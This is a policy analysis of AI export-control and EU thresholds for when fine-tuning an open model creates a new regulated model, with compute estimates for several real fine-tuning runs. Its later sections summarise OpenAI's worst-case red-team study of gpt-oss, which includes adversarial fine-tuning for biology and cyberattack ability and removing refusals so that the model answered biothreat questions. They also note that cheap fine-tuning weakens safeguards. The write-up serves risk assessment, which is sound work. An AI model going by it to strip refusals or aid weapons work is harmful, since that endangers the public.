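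A provider can rule out most cases from a customer's computing use, without knowing much about the model. At 40 percent utilisation, 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations take about 17.5 million H100-hours. Even at full utilisation and in the faster 8-bit format, they take about 3.5 million. A provider could therefore ignore any customer using fewer than 3.5 million H100-hours, except in the unusual cases where synthetic data makes another model's training count towards the total. This screening would miss a customer who divided the work among several providers.

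Validated end users had much heavier duties:

- **Chip accounts.** Every six months, they had to report the number and type of advanced chips at each facility, including chips lost, broken or resold. Operators with national status also had to list their customers.
- **Usage logs.** They had to record how customers used the data centre, including its fine-tuning tools. This duty was due to start in January 2026.
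- **Audits.** They had to keep records for five years and let BIS inspect both the records and the facilities. An accredited outside assessor had to certify their security every year.
- **Location checks.** Applicants for national status had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring the delay in messages between the chips and nearby secure servers.

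The location check relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of it. A slower reply does not prove that the chip is farther away, because network congestion can also cause delay. The method can help find a missing chip but cannot show what the chip is computing.

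Of these records, only the logs were likely to show how much fine-tuning a customer had done. The guidelines made the operator responsible for monitoring compliance with paragraph 7, but did not specify how to count a customer's operations or require the operator to report large training runs.

BIS could in practice punish an operator that broke the conditions by revoking its validated status and refusing it more chips. An operator that had built a data centre for Nvidia chips would need a steady supply of them, so this threat was more credible than the one the control on weights posed to a foreign developer with no assets in the United States.

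### How much training the chip allowances permitted

The annual allowance without a licence was 26.9 million TPP per buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, these chips perform

1,700 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

and need about 3.7 × 10⁷ seconds, or 14 months, for 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That was the least fine-tuning that could have turned an open model into a controlled one. The table gives the same calculation for the larger allowances, assuming that all the chips work on a single job.

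| Allowance | TPP | H100 equivalent | Time for 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer without a licence, per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 14 months |
| One country under ordinary licences, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 15 days |
| One company with national status in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 7 days |
| The same company in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 2 days |

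A country could double its quota of 790 million TPP by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. Chips delivered before 2025 and those of validated end users did not count towards the quota.

Even the smallest allowance, 1,700 H100s, was ample for most fine-tuning. With that many chips, a company could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in about 17 hours. A job of 10²⁴ operations, more than 20 times larger, would take 17 days. The allowance was renewable, so a company could buy 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 in January, then use all 3,400 to perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in seven months. Training in 8-bit format would roughly halve the time. Buying through subsidiaries would not have increased the allowance, because BIS counted all purchases against the ultimate parent.

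A company that wanted more chips could apply for a licence. BIS would presume approval until the country's quota ran out and refuse applications after that. With a tenth of the quota, or 5,000 H100s, a company could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in about five months. But it would have had to compete for those chips with every other large buyer in the country that lacked validated status, including companies that needed them to serve users.

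The chip caps alone would therefore have restricted very few fine-tuners. They limited how many chips a buyer or a country could acquire, but not how long the chips ran or what they were used to train. They also did not apply to chips that a second-tier company rented abroad. The Brazilian company could have rented 10,000 H100s in Virginia for any fine-tuning that did not produce a 4E091 model. BIS expected the caps to let second-tier users develop "any AI models short of the frontier", while making it harder to build the largest clusters or divert chips to China.

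The caps could still have affected fine-tuners indirectly, by moving computing into data centres covered by paragraph 7. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) expected this for financial reasons. The owner of a new data centre usually has large loans to repay. An owner who had to wait for national status before filling the data centre with chips would probably lease it to a US or allied cloud company that already had universal status. Local developers would then rent computing from an operator that had to log their fine-tuning and obtain permission for the largest jobs.

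Harithas also argued that the caps would become tighter as chips improved. The national quota of about 50,000 H100s was equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 13,000 GB300s. Because BIS set the quota in TPP, a country could import fewer of the newer chips, but their combined computing power would be the same. A fine-tuning job of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 15 days with a full quota of any of the three chips. The country's computing power would still shrink relative to the largest clusters elsewhere, which matters more to a company training a leading model from scratch than to one fine-tuning an existing model.

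### Reactions to the rule

On the day the rule was released, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it "misguided" and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, objected that the government was rushing out a major change days before a new president took office and without meaningful input from industry.

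The cloud company Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which Harithas thought would probably take it over the 7 percent limit for a single second-tier country. Oracle executive Ken Glueck published three blog posts against the policy between December 2024 and February 2025. These companies all stood to lose sales or investments, so their opposition is weak evidence about the rule's effect on security. It is better evidence that the conditions on data centres would have had immediate costs. The control on weights, by contrast, did not yet apply to any known model.

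The European Commission objected that the rule restricted some EU member states but not others. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland and the Baltic states had particular reason to resent second-tier status because they had supported US security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

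The largest losses would probably have been in Asia. Harithas cited projections from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Malaysia's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, chips imported under the national quota would have used only 70 megawatts of that capacity. The rest would have had to serve validated operators, use less advanced chips or do other work. India had about 3,000 megawatts planned, but more of it was for US cloud companies that could obtain universal status.

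Malaysia's growth also shows why US officials were worried. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity there by 2027. Some second-tier countries, however, stood to gain from the rule. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip, and could now buy small quantities without one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its decision to abandon the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline for the 67 public comments. Its Federal Register entry later lists the rulemaking as "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion".

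#### Would the rule have favoured open models?

Harithas made the criticism most relevant to fine-tuning, which was that the rule would have given second-tier countries a reason to develop open models. The control on weights did not apply to a model trained on US-controlled chips if its developer published it. China already contributed the most open models, so the rule might have strengthened a Chinese-led alternative to American AI.

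He also saw a difficulty with this argument. Most second-tier developers would have to rent the chips for a training run above 10²⁶ operations, and could not prove in advance that they would publish the result. A cloud provider might refuse them because it would share the blame if they kept the model closed. The guidelines for validated end users said they did not prevent intentional publication, but did not explain what an operator should do about a customer who had only promised to publish.

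The rule would have given fine-tuners little incentive to publish their models, because almost all of them were far below the thresholds and could keep their models closed anyway. Harithas's other suggestion is more plausible for fine-tuners: developers short of chips might work harder on efficient training and start from good Chinese open models, since fine-tuning takes much less computing than building a model from scratch. But developers also had reasons to do this without the rule, and because it was never enforced, there is no direct evidence of how much difference it would have made.

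#### The case for the conditions

The Biden administration argued that the United States should not let a technology as important as AI move offshore. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet published with the rule, states the aim of ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The conditions on data centres served this aim by allowing American companies to expand abroad under security standards, and BIS could inspect their compliance.

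Defenders also argued that the caps would affect few countries. More than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was in the United States, and more than three-quarters was in the first tier as a whole. Harithas replied that this overlooked countries whose plans depended on future growth, and that forbidding a country to compete is different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed.

His evidence favoured the defenders, at least in the short term, on whether those countries could turn to China for chips. Huawei's AI chips were one or two generations behind Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis expected China to produce 1.8 million of them by the end of 2025, while US laboratories and cloud companies were expected to install 14.3 million chips that were more powerful in the United States alone. China would probably need most of its own supply at home. Chip controls could not, however, limit access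 to Chinese open models, which were available to anyone.

### The decision not to enforce

Harithas thought in February 2025 that the Trump administration would more likely than not keep the rule and expand it. But on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not keep the rule. It told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised to formally rescind and replace it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a client note that the law firm Morrison Foerster updated after the announcement.

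BIS gave two main reasons in its press release. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new regulatory requirements, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Companies and foreign governments had raised similar objections since January. BIS did not discuss the fine-tuning thresholds or say whether heavy fine-tuning abroad was a risk. It said it still intended to keep advanced AI technology away from adversaries.

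The announcement did not change the regulations. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade rules, still included paragraph 7 and its 25 percent limit in a copy last checked on 26 August 2026, fifteen months after BIS stopped enforcing them.

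## Real fine-tuning runs: how much compute they used and what they changed

BIS abandoned its fine-tuning thresholds before any company had to apply them. Several developers have since published enough detail about their base models, chips and training times to estimate how their models would have compared with the thresholds. Most were well below both 25 percent of total training and 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The exceptions are two coding models from the American company Cursor, which put several times as much compute into an open Chinese model as its original developer had.

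### How good the estimates are

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Moonshot's report on the preceding model, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND formula. Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 further, with the same number of active parameters, so Epoch AI's estimate implies about 30 trillion tokens in total, including K2's.

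Companies that fine-tune rarely publish token counts, but some say how many chips they used and for how long. When compute is estimated from those figures, the most uncertain part is utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed actually achieved. The earlier estimates assumed 40 percent, which may be too high for newer chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent in steady running for a model trained on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. These figures are based on a peak speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the B200 is about as fast. A range of 20 to 40 percent seems reasonable for both chips.

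The two methods can disagree even for a well-documented model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. At 40 percent utilisation that is 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, but Epoch AI's estimate is 4.9 × 10²⁴, which would require utilisation of about 65 percent. Errors of this size matter only when a model is close to a limit.

### Two models from second-tier countries

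AI Singapore, a national research programme, continued training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on about 200 billion tokens, largely in Southeast Asian languages, for its SEA-LION family of models. This took roughly 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (200 × 10⁹), or 8.4 × 10²², operations. Epoch AI estimates that training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so AI Singapore's training accounts for about 1.3 percent of the total.

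The Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI and the company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model unrelated to Kimi K2, in 2025. It starts from Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If a developer trains a whole model without changing its size, fine-tuning's share of the total compute depends only on the number of tokens. The K2 Think team would have had to train on 6 trillion tokens to reach 25 percent of the total. Fine-tuning a model of this size to reason normally takes billions of tokens.

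Both developers also published their weights, so 4E091 would not have covered either model at any size.

### Thomson and Tenet

Two legal AI models show what a company can do with a few hundred chips. The information company Thomson Reuters built Thomson-1.0-Large from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 17 billion active parameters. Chen, Parker and colleagues, in *Thomson*, report that they never had more than 368 B200s and that the final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. If the whole cluster ran for three weeks (1.81 million seconds) at 40 percent utilisation, it performed

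368 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (1.81 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.0 × 10²³ operations

and half as many at 20 percent. The cost supports the assumption about the cluster: $450,000 for 185,000 GPU-hours is about $2.40 an hour, a believable price.

The base model's training compute is harder to estimate, and Epoch AI gives no figure for it. Its estimate for an earlier Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B, implies about 36 trillion training tokens. If Qwen3.5-397B used the same number, its training took 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and Thomson Reuters's fine-tuning made up 8 to 14 percent of the combined total. If Alibaba used only 18 trillion tokens, the upper figure rises to about 25 percent, at the limit. A regulator who knew only the chips and the dates, and assumed full utilisation, would calculate 29 percent even with 36 trillion tokens.

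Harvey, an American company that sells AI to law firms, started from Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes two months of reinforcement learning on about 150 B300s, which is 7.0 × 10²³ operations at 40 percent utilisation. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters but no token count. If Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens, as it apparently did for K2.5, training the base model took 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and Harvey's fine-tuning added less than 4 percent to that.

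Even the hardware estimate of 7 × 10²³ operations is probably far too high. Each pass through Harvey's training tasks produced about 10,000 attempts, and an attempt could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Harvey also trained only a small add-on set of weights, which saves about a third of the usual training arithmetic because no changes to the frozen weights have to be calculated. Generating and learning from one token then takes about 6N operations. At 300,000 tokens per attempt, a pass takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations, so Harvey would have needed several hundred passes to reach the hardware estimate. More likely, the chips did much less arithmetic than the utilisation figure assumes, since they are often idle between data transfers when generating text one token at a time, or the two months included experiments. Ten passes would take 2 × 10²² operations, a thirty-fifth of the hardware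 estimate.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor makes a programming tool with a built-in AI agent. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the company built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5. Cursor first continued pretraining the model on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks like those its customers give the agent.

The report gives no total for the compute, but Cursor employee Lee Robinson did after outsiders identified the base model in March 2026. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's guide to the Kimi models, quotes Robinson as writing that about a quarter of "the compute spent on the final model" came from the base and the rest from Cursor. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) paraphrases this as a quarter of the pretraining, a narrower claim, but Robinson's own words cover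 all the training. On Epoch AI's figure for the base, Cursor added

3 × (5.8 × 10²⁴) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

for a total of 2.3 × 10²⁵.

Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes a successor that used more compute and was built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. According to Cursor, 85 percent of the model's compute went into the company's own additional training and reinforcement learning. Cursor therefore used 5.7 times (0.85 ÷ 0.15) as much compute as Moonshot had, or 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which brings the total to 3.9 × 10²⁵.

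These figures depend on a percentage from Cursor and an estimate of another developer's training compute. Cursor may also have measured compute in GPU-hours or money, which would not convert exactly into operations. It is also unclear whether Cursor counted the attempts that the model generates during reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N operations for generating each token of an attempt, 2N for checking it against a reference copy of the model, and 6N for learning from it. If Cursor counted only the 6N, and all its additional training was reinforcement learning, its contribution to Composer 2.5 was 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations and the total was about 6 × 10²⁵.

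### Applying the two limits

The table uses the central estimates for each base model. "Added share" means fine-tuning as a percentage of all training.

| Derived model | Base (operations) | Fine-tuning (operations) | Added share | Over 25 percent? | Over 2.5 × 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.4 × 10²² | 1.3% | No | No |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3–6 × 10²³ | 8–14% | No | No |
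| Tenet | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | at most 7 × 10²³ | under 4% | No | No |
| Composer 2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 75% | Yes | No |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 85% | Yes | Yes |

Composer 2 shows the effect of the words "whichever is higher". Three-quarters of its training was new, so it would have counted as a new model under a 25 percent limit alone. It stayed within the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance because the fixed limit was higher than a quarter of the total. The margin was modest. If Kimi K2.5 took 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 45 percent more than Epoch AI estimates, Cursor's contribution would reach the fixed limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵.

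Composer 2.5 exceeded both limits but still would not have been a controlled item, because its total training compute was well below 10²⁶ operations. ArentFox Schiff's interpretation gives the same results, because the open models of 2026 apparently used too little training compute to raise the moving floor above 10²⁶.

None of the five runs exceeds the fixed figure while staying under the percentage. A run could do so only if its published base model had been trained with at least 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's table, which runs to mid-2025, lists Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵, about half that amount, and xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open-source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported that Musk had promised to open Grok 3. Fine-tuning it with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations would account for only 5 percent of the total, and a developer could add about 1.5 ×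 10²⁶ before passing 25 percent.

### Whether any derived model has reached 10²⁶

No derived model is known to have reached 10²⁶ operations. Of those with usable figures, Composer 2.5 came closest, at about 40 percent of the threshold. Kimi K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2.5, but to reach 10²⁶ Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as Epoch AI's estimate implies for K2.5.

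A derived model could pass the threshold fairly soon, however. If a company repeated Cursor's proportions with Kimi K3 as the base, K3's 1.9 × 10²⁵ would be 15 percent of the total, which would come to about 1.25 × 10²⁶. If the company kept that model closed, it would have fallen under 4E091. But if Moonshot trained K3 on only 15.5 trillion tokens, the same proportions would give a total of about 6.5 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. The result again depends on the base model's token count, which Moonshot has not published.

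Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. That would be about 4 × 10²⁶ operations if the comparison is with Composer 2.5. The allowance for fine-tuning an open model would not apply, because there is no open base. Developers who can afford to fine-tune at this scale can also afford to train their own models, so few derived models may exceed 10²⁶ operations.

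### How well compute predicts capability

Within a single training recipe, more compute produces a better model. Cursor tested this on a smaller Qwen model by continuing its training at three levels of compute, then giving all three versions the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after the continued training also earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning. In the full Composer 2 run, each doubling of compute reduced the error on Cursor's own code by roughly the same amount, so the tenth unit of compute improved the model much less than the first.

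The relationship between compute and capability is much looser across different developers and years. The Epoch AI index combines many benchmarks into one capability score, on which eight points is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.5 scores 148. xAI's Grok 4 scores within a point of that, although it came out half a year earlier and used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 86 times as many as Kimi K2.5. The original GPT-4 scores 126, despite using more than three times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Grok 4 used more than eight times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

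Better methods account for much of this. In its announcement of *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI claims that the model has 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. If that is right, 4 × 10²⁵ operations with the newer methods achieve as much as 10²⁶ with the older ones. Each such gain lets developers do more under a threshold fixed in operations, and the AI Diffusion Rule had no mechanism for lowering its threshold automatically.

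The gains from fine-tuning depend heavily on what the developer is trying to improve. Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on Cursor's own programming benchmark, against 36.0 for its base, Kimi K2.5. On a public benchmark of software repairs in several languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7 percent. Moonshot reports 73.0 for the base on that benchmark, while Cursor measured 65.1 with its own tools. Thomson improved from 70.6 to 85.7 percent on a set of long legal tasks and from 73.0 to 78.5 on average across all its benchmarks, but got worse at coding. Cursor used roughly 30 to 60 times as many additional operations as Thomson Reuters. The tests differ too much to rank the two models, but a regulator could not have predicted these results from the compute figures.

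Tenet almost doubled the number of unseen legal tasks that Kimi K3 completed in full, a gain of nine percentage points. On the hardest questions in a separate test of professional reasoning, its score rose only from 36.0 to 36.8 percent, which Harvey does not consider statistically significant. Harvey also raised the unmodified Kimi K3's score on a benchmark of corporate legal work from 58.8 to 67.5 percent by running it with different software and direct access to the files. That improvement involved no training, so a training licence would not have applied to it.

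### OpenAI's worst-case test

These results are little evidence of danger, because better legal research is not a security threat. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI studied directly how dangerous the model could become if someone fine-tuned it for harm. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open models had mostly tested whether the released version refused dangerous requests, which is little guide to what a determined attacker could make of it.

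The team imagined an attacker with expert staff, good training software and a seven-figure US-dollar computing budget, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It further trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, producing one version for biology and another for cyberattacks. It compared these with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had judged that model to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm.

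In biology, the fine-tuned model improved substantially on many tests. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On these, the model scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

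In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and tested it on harder ones. Its score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated company networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. The researchers attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, so further practice on cyber tasks could add little.

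*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, and it released gpt-oss. The researchers also acknowledge technical limits in the study. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous. On the other hand, they used fairly little training data and simple tools, and did not try to restore the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training.

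OpenAI's worst-case attacker would have stayed within the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance, because the rule applies the higher of two limits. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilisation, $1 million buys about 7 × 10²³ operations and $10 million buys 7 × 10²⁴. By Epoch AI's figure for the base model's compute, the attacker would pass the first limit, 25 percent of total compute, after spending about $2.3 million. But the full assumed budget of $10 million is less than a third of what it would take to reach the second, fixed limit.

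The reassuring result in cybersecurity also dates from 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October 2026 the best open model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the best closed ones. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 per attack. A limit on additional training does not address this danger, because the open model could already produce such attacks.

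Not all open models have this ability, and their size does not indicate which ones do. Kimi K3 was the largest open model when it was released in July 2026, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported that a British government test put its cyber skills far behind those of the leading closed models. Fine-tuning K3 and GLM-5.3 with the same amount of compute would therefore result in very different cyber risks.

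### What cheap changes can do

Removing refusals was the most consequential change in OpenAI's study and one of the easier ones. Wallace and colleagues produced a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no dangerous requests and kept its general abilities. On a test covering the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the modified version scored above the human experts. They attribute most of the biology model's improvement to the loss of refusals and to web browsing. A capable model that refuses is of little use to someone seeking help with a weapon, so removing the refusals can matter more than months of additional training.

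NTIA had warned that a hostile user could do this and then distribute the altered model freely. A threshold of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations could not prevent this, and BIS did not suggest that it would.

Safeguards can also weaken when a developer isn't trying to weaken them. Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London trained a version of Qwen3.5-397B, called Snowdon, to follow different values. Its score on a test of political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3 percent. But its robustness score fell from 66.7 to 42.2, and its score under adversarial testing, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour, fell from 95.9 to 78.8. The Thomson model scored higher than Snowdon on these last two measures, at 60.3 and 93.4, but still below the original model. Chen and colleagues designed their training to preserve existing abilities, and a less careful developer could lose more of them without noticing.

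Distillation is another way to change a model with little compute, because much of the compute went into training the model that supplies the examples. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American laboratory Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. A model can also learn from its own output. Harvey trained GLM-5.2 on the model's own more thorough attempts at reviewing documents for company takeovers, and the share of the grading criteria it met rose from 46.1 to 60.1 percent. Letting the untrained model delegate parts of the work had brought only a small gain over the best existing system, which met 43.8 percent.

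Fine-tuning does not always work. When OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a more capable model, a precursor of o3, its hacking scores barely improved. Training probably helped Harvey's model more because that model could already review documents but delegated too little of the work, a habit that training can correct quickly. The hacking puzzles required persistence and general problem-solving, which a few hundred examples are unlikely to teach.

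### Compute as a filter

Compute remains attractive to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts and tell at once whether the run is anywhere near 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists, and tests like OpenAI's need biologists, security specialists and several weeks of work.

A high threshold also exempts small developers. Reaching the fixed limit takes about $35 million, nearly 80 times the price of Thomson's final run. Among the models in the table, only Cursor's Composer 2.5 passed the limit, so the rule would not have applied to almost all fine-tuners. The gpt-oss study's cyber results also give some support to a high threshold, since a skilled team with a modest budget could not improve the model's cyber abilities much.

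That argument applies to new abilities that take a lot of compute to create, but not to removing refusals, which takes little compute, or to abilities that an open base model already has. Reinforcement learning is an intermediate case. It can produce large gains in a narrow field with little compute, and two reasonable ways of counting its operations can differ by a factor of 35, as with Tenet.

The final run is also only part of a developer's spending. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that final runs made up between 10 and 23 percent of research computing costs at three AI companies, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on other work, including experiments. The rule would not have counted this work, but it helps a developer get more from each operation in the final run. Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million on development in total,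 including staff, while its final run cost less than $500,000.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. To catch an attacker who spends $1 million, a government would have to set the limit at about 7 × 10²³ operations, close to the upper estimates for Thomson and Tenet. To catch someone who only wants to remove a model's refusals, it would probably have to set the limit even lower, and would then require licences for work like Singapore's training of models in Southeast Asian languages.

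## European and Californian tests for modified models

The European Union and California have also had to decide how much a company must change someone else's model before the law treats the result as the company's own. Both relied mainly on training compute, as BIS did, but neither required a licence.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under the Act, fine-tuning can create a new model, but the Act does not specify how much fine-tuning this takes. The European Commission, the EU executive with sole power to enforce these duties, proposed an answer in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the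 Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

### The EU's one-third test

The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. The Commission can also designate models trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

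Under the EU test, a downstream developer becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. This equals 25 percent of the original and modification compute combined, the share in Perkins Coie's reading of the AI Diffusion Rule. But the EU test has no fixed allowance alongside the share, so it covers much smaller runs. One third of 10²⁵ operations costs about $4.7 million at the $2 per H100-hour assumed earlier, compared with $35 million for the American figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵.

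The annex to the guidelines describes a language model with 1.54 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens. Its training took

6 × (1.54 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.66 × 10²³ operations

so the limit for a modifier is about 5.5 × 10²². If a company in Lisbon continues the training on another 8 trillion tokens, it adds 7.4 × 10²² operations, or 44 percent of the original compute, and becomes a provider. The job would take 64 H100s about 34 days and cost roughly $100,000.

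The company is not a provider if it instead uses the same 8 trillion tokens to modify another model in the annex, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. This modification takes slightly more computing, 8.2 × 10²² operations, but that is only 22 percent of the computing used to train the original model.

The Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed limit would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. This reasoning works well for base models trained on similar amounts of data. When the amounts differ, as in the Lisbon example, the share depends on how long the original developer trained its model, which has little to do with how much the modifier changed it.

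#### When the base model's compute is unknown

If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at one third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not.

Suppose the Lisbon company adds 10²⁴ operations to an open model whose developer has disclosed neither the compute nor the amount of data. The company would be well below the limit for a base model with systemic risk. It would exceed the limit for a base model without systemic risk thirtyfold and become a provider, even though that model is less advanced. The upper estimate for Harvey's Tenet, 7 × 10²³ operations, also falls between the two limits.

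The substitute limits are one third of the smallest amount of compute that would put a model in each category, so not knowing how much compute the base model took usually makes the test stricter. If the base model in the example had really taken 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the ordinary limit would have been 3 × 10²⁴, and the company would not have been a provider. The company therefore has good reason to estimate the figure. The Commission accepts any method that the company believes is accurate to within 30 percent, if the company documents its assumptions. For an open-weight model, the number of parameters is public, but the number of training tokens is harder to determine.

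### What the Commission counts

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the Commission counts as training compute only the operations that contribute directly to updating the weights. For a model with systemic risk, and when deciding whether a model has it, the Commission counts nearly everything that improves the model's abilities before release.

This wider count includes the operations used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The same reasoning suggests that a model's attempts during reinforcement learning count too. If a model generates ten tokens for each one it trains on, as in the earlier examples, including the attempts raises the count for a fine-tuning run from 10²⁴ operations to 4.3 × 10²⁴. If the base model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the limit is 4 × 10²⁴, so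 counting the attempts would make the modifier a provider.

The Commission also settled several points that BIS had left open or handled awkwardly. A developer who merges models must add up the compute behind all the combined weights. Compute used for experiments counts only if their results go into the model, and compute used for testing does not count. In distillation, the compute used to train the model that supplies the examples does not count, though it could under the BIS rule. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, as it does under the American rule.

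### What a modifier has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. These duties cover only the modification, so the Lisbon company would document its own 8 trillion tokens, not the original 18 trillion.

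If the company releases its model without charge under a free and open-source licence, it needs only the copyright policy and the data summary. A licence does not qualify if it limits commercial use or requires large companies to obtain separate permission.

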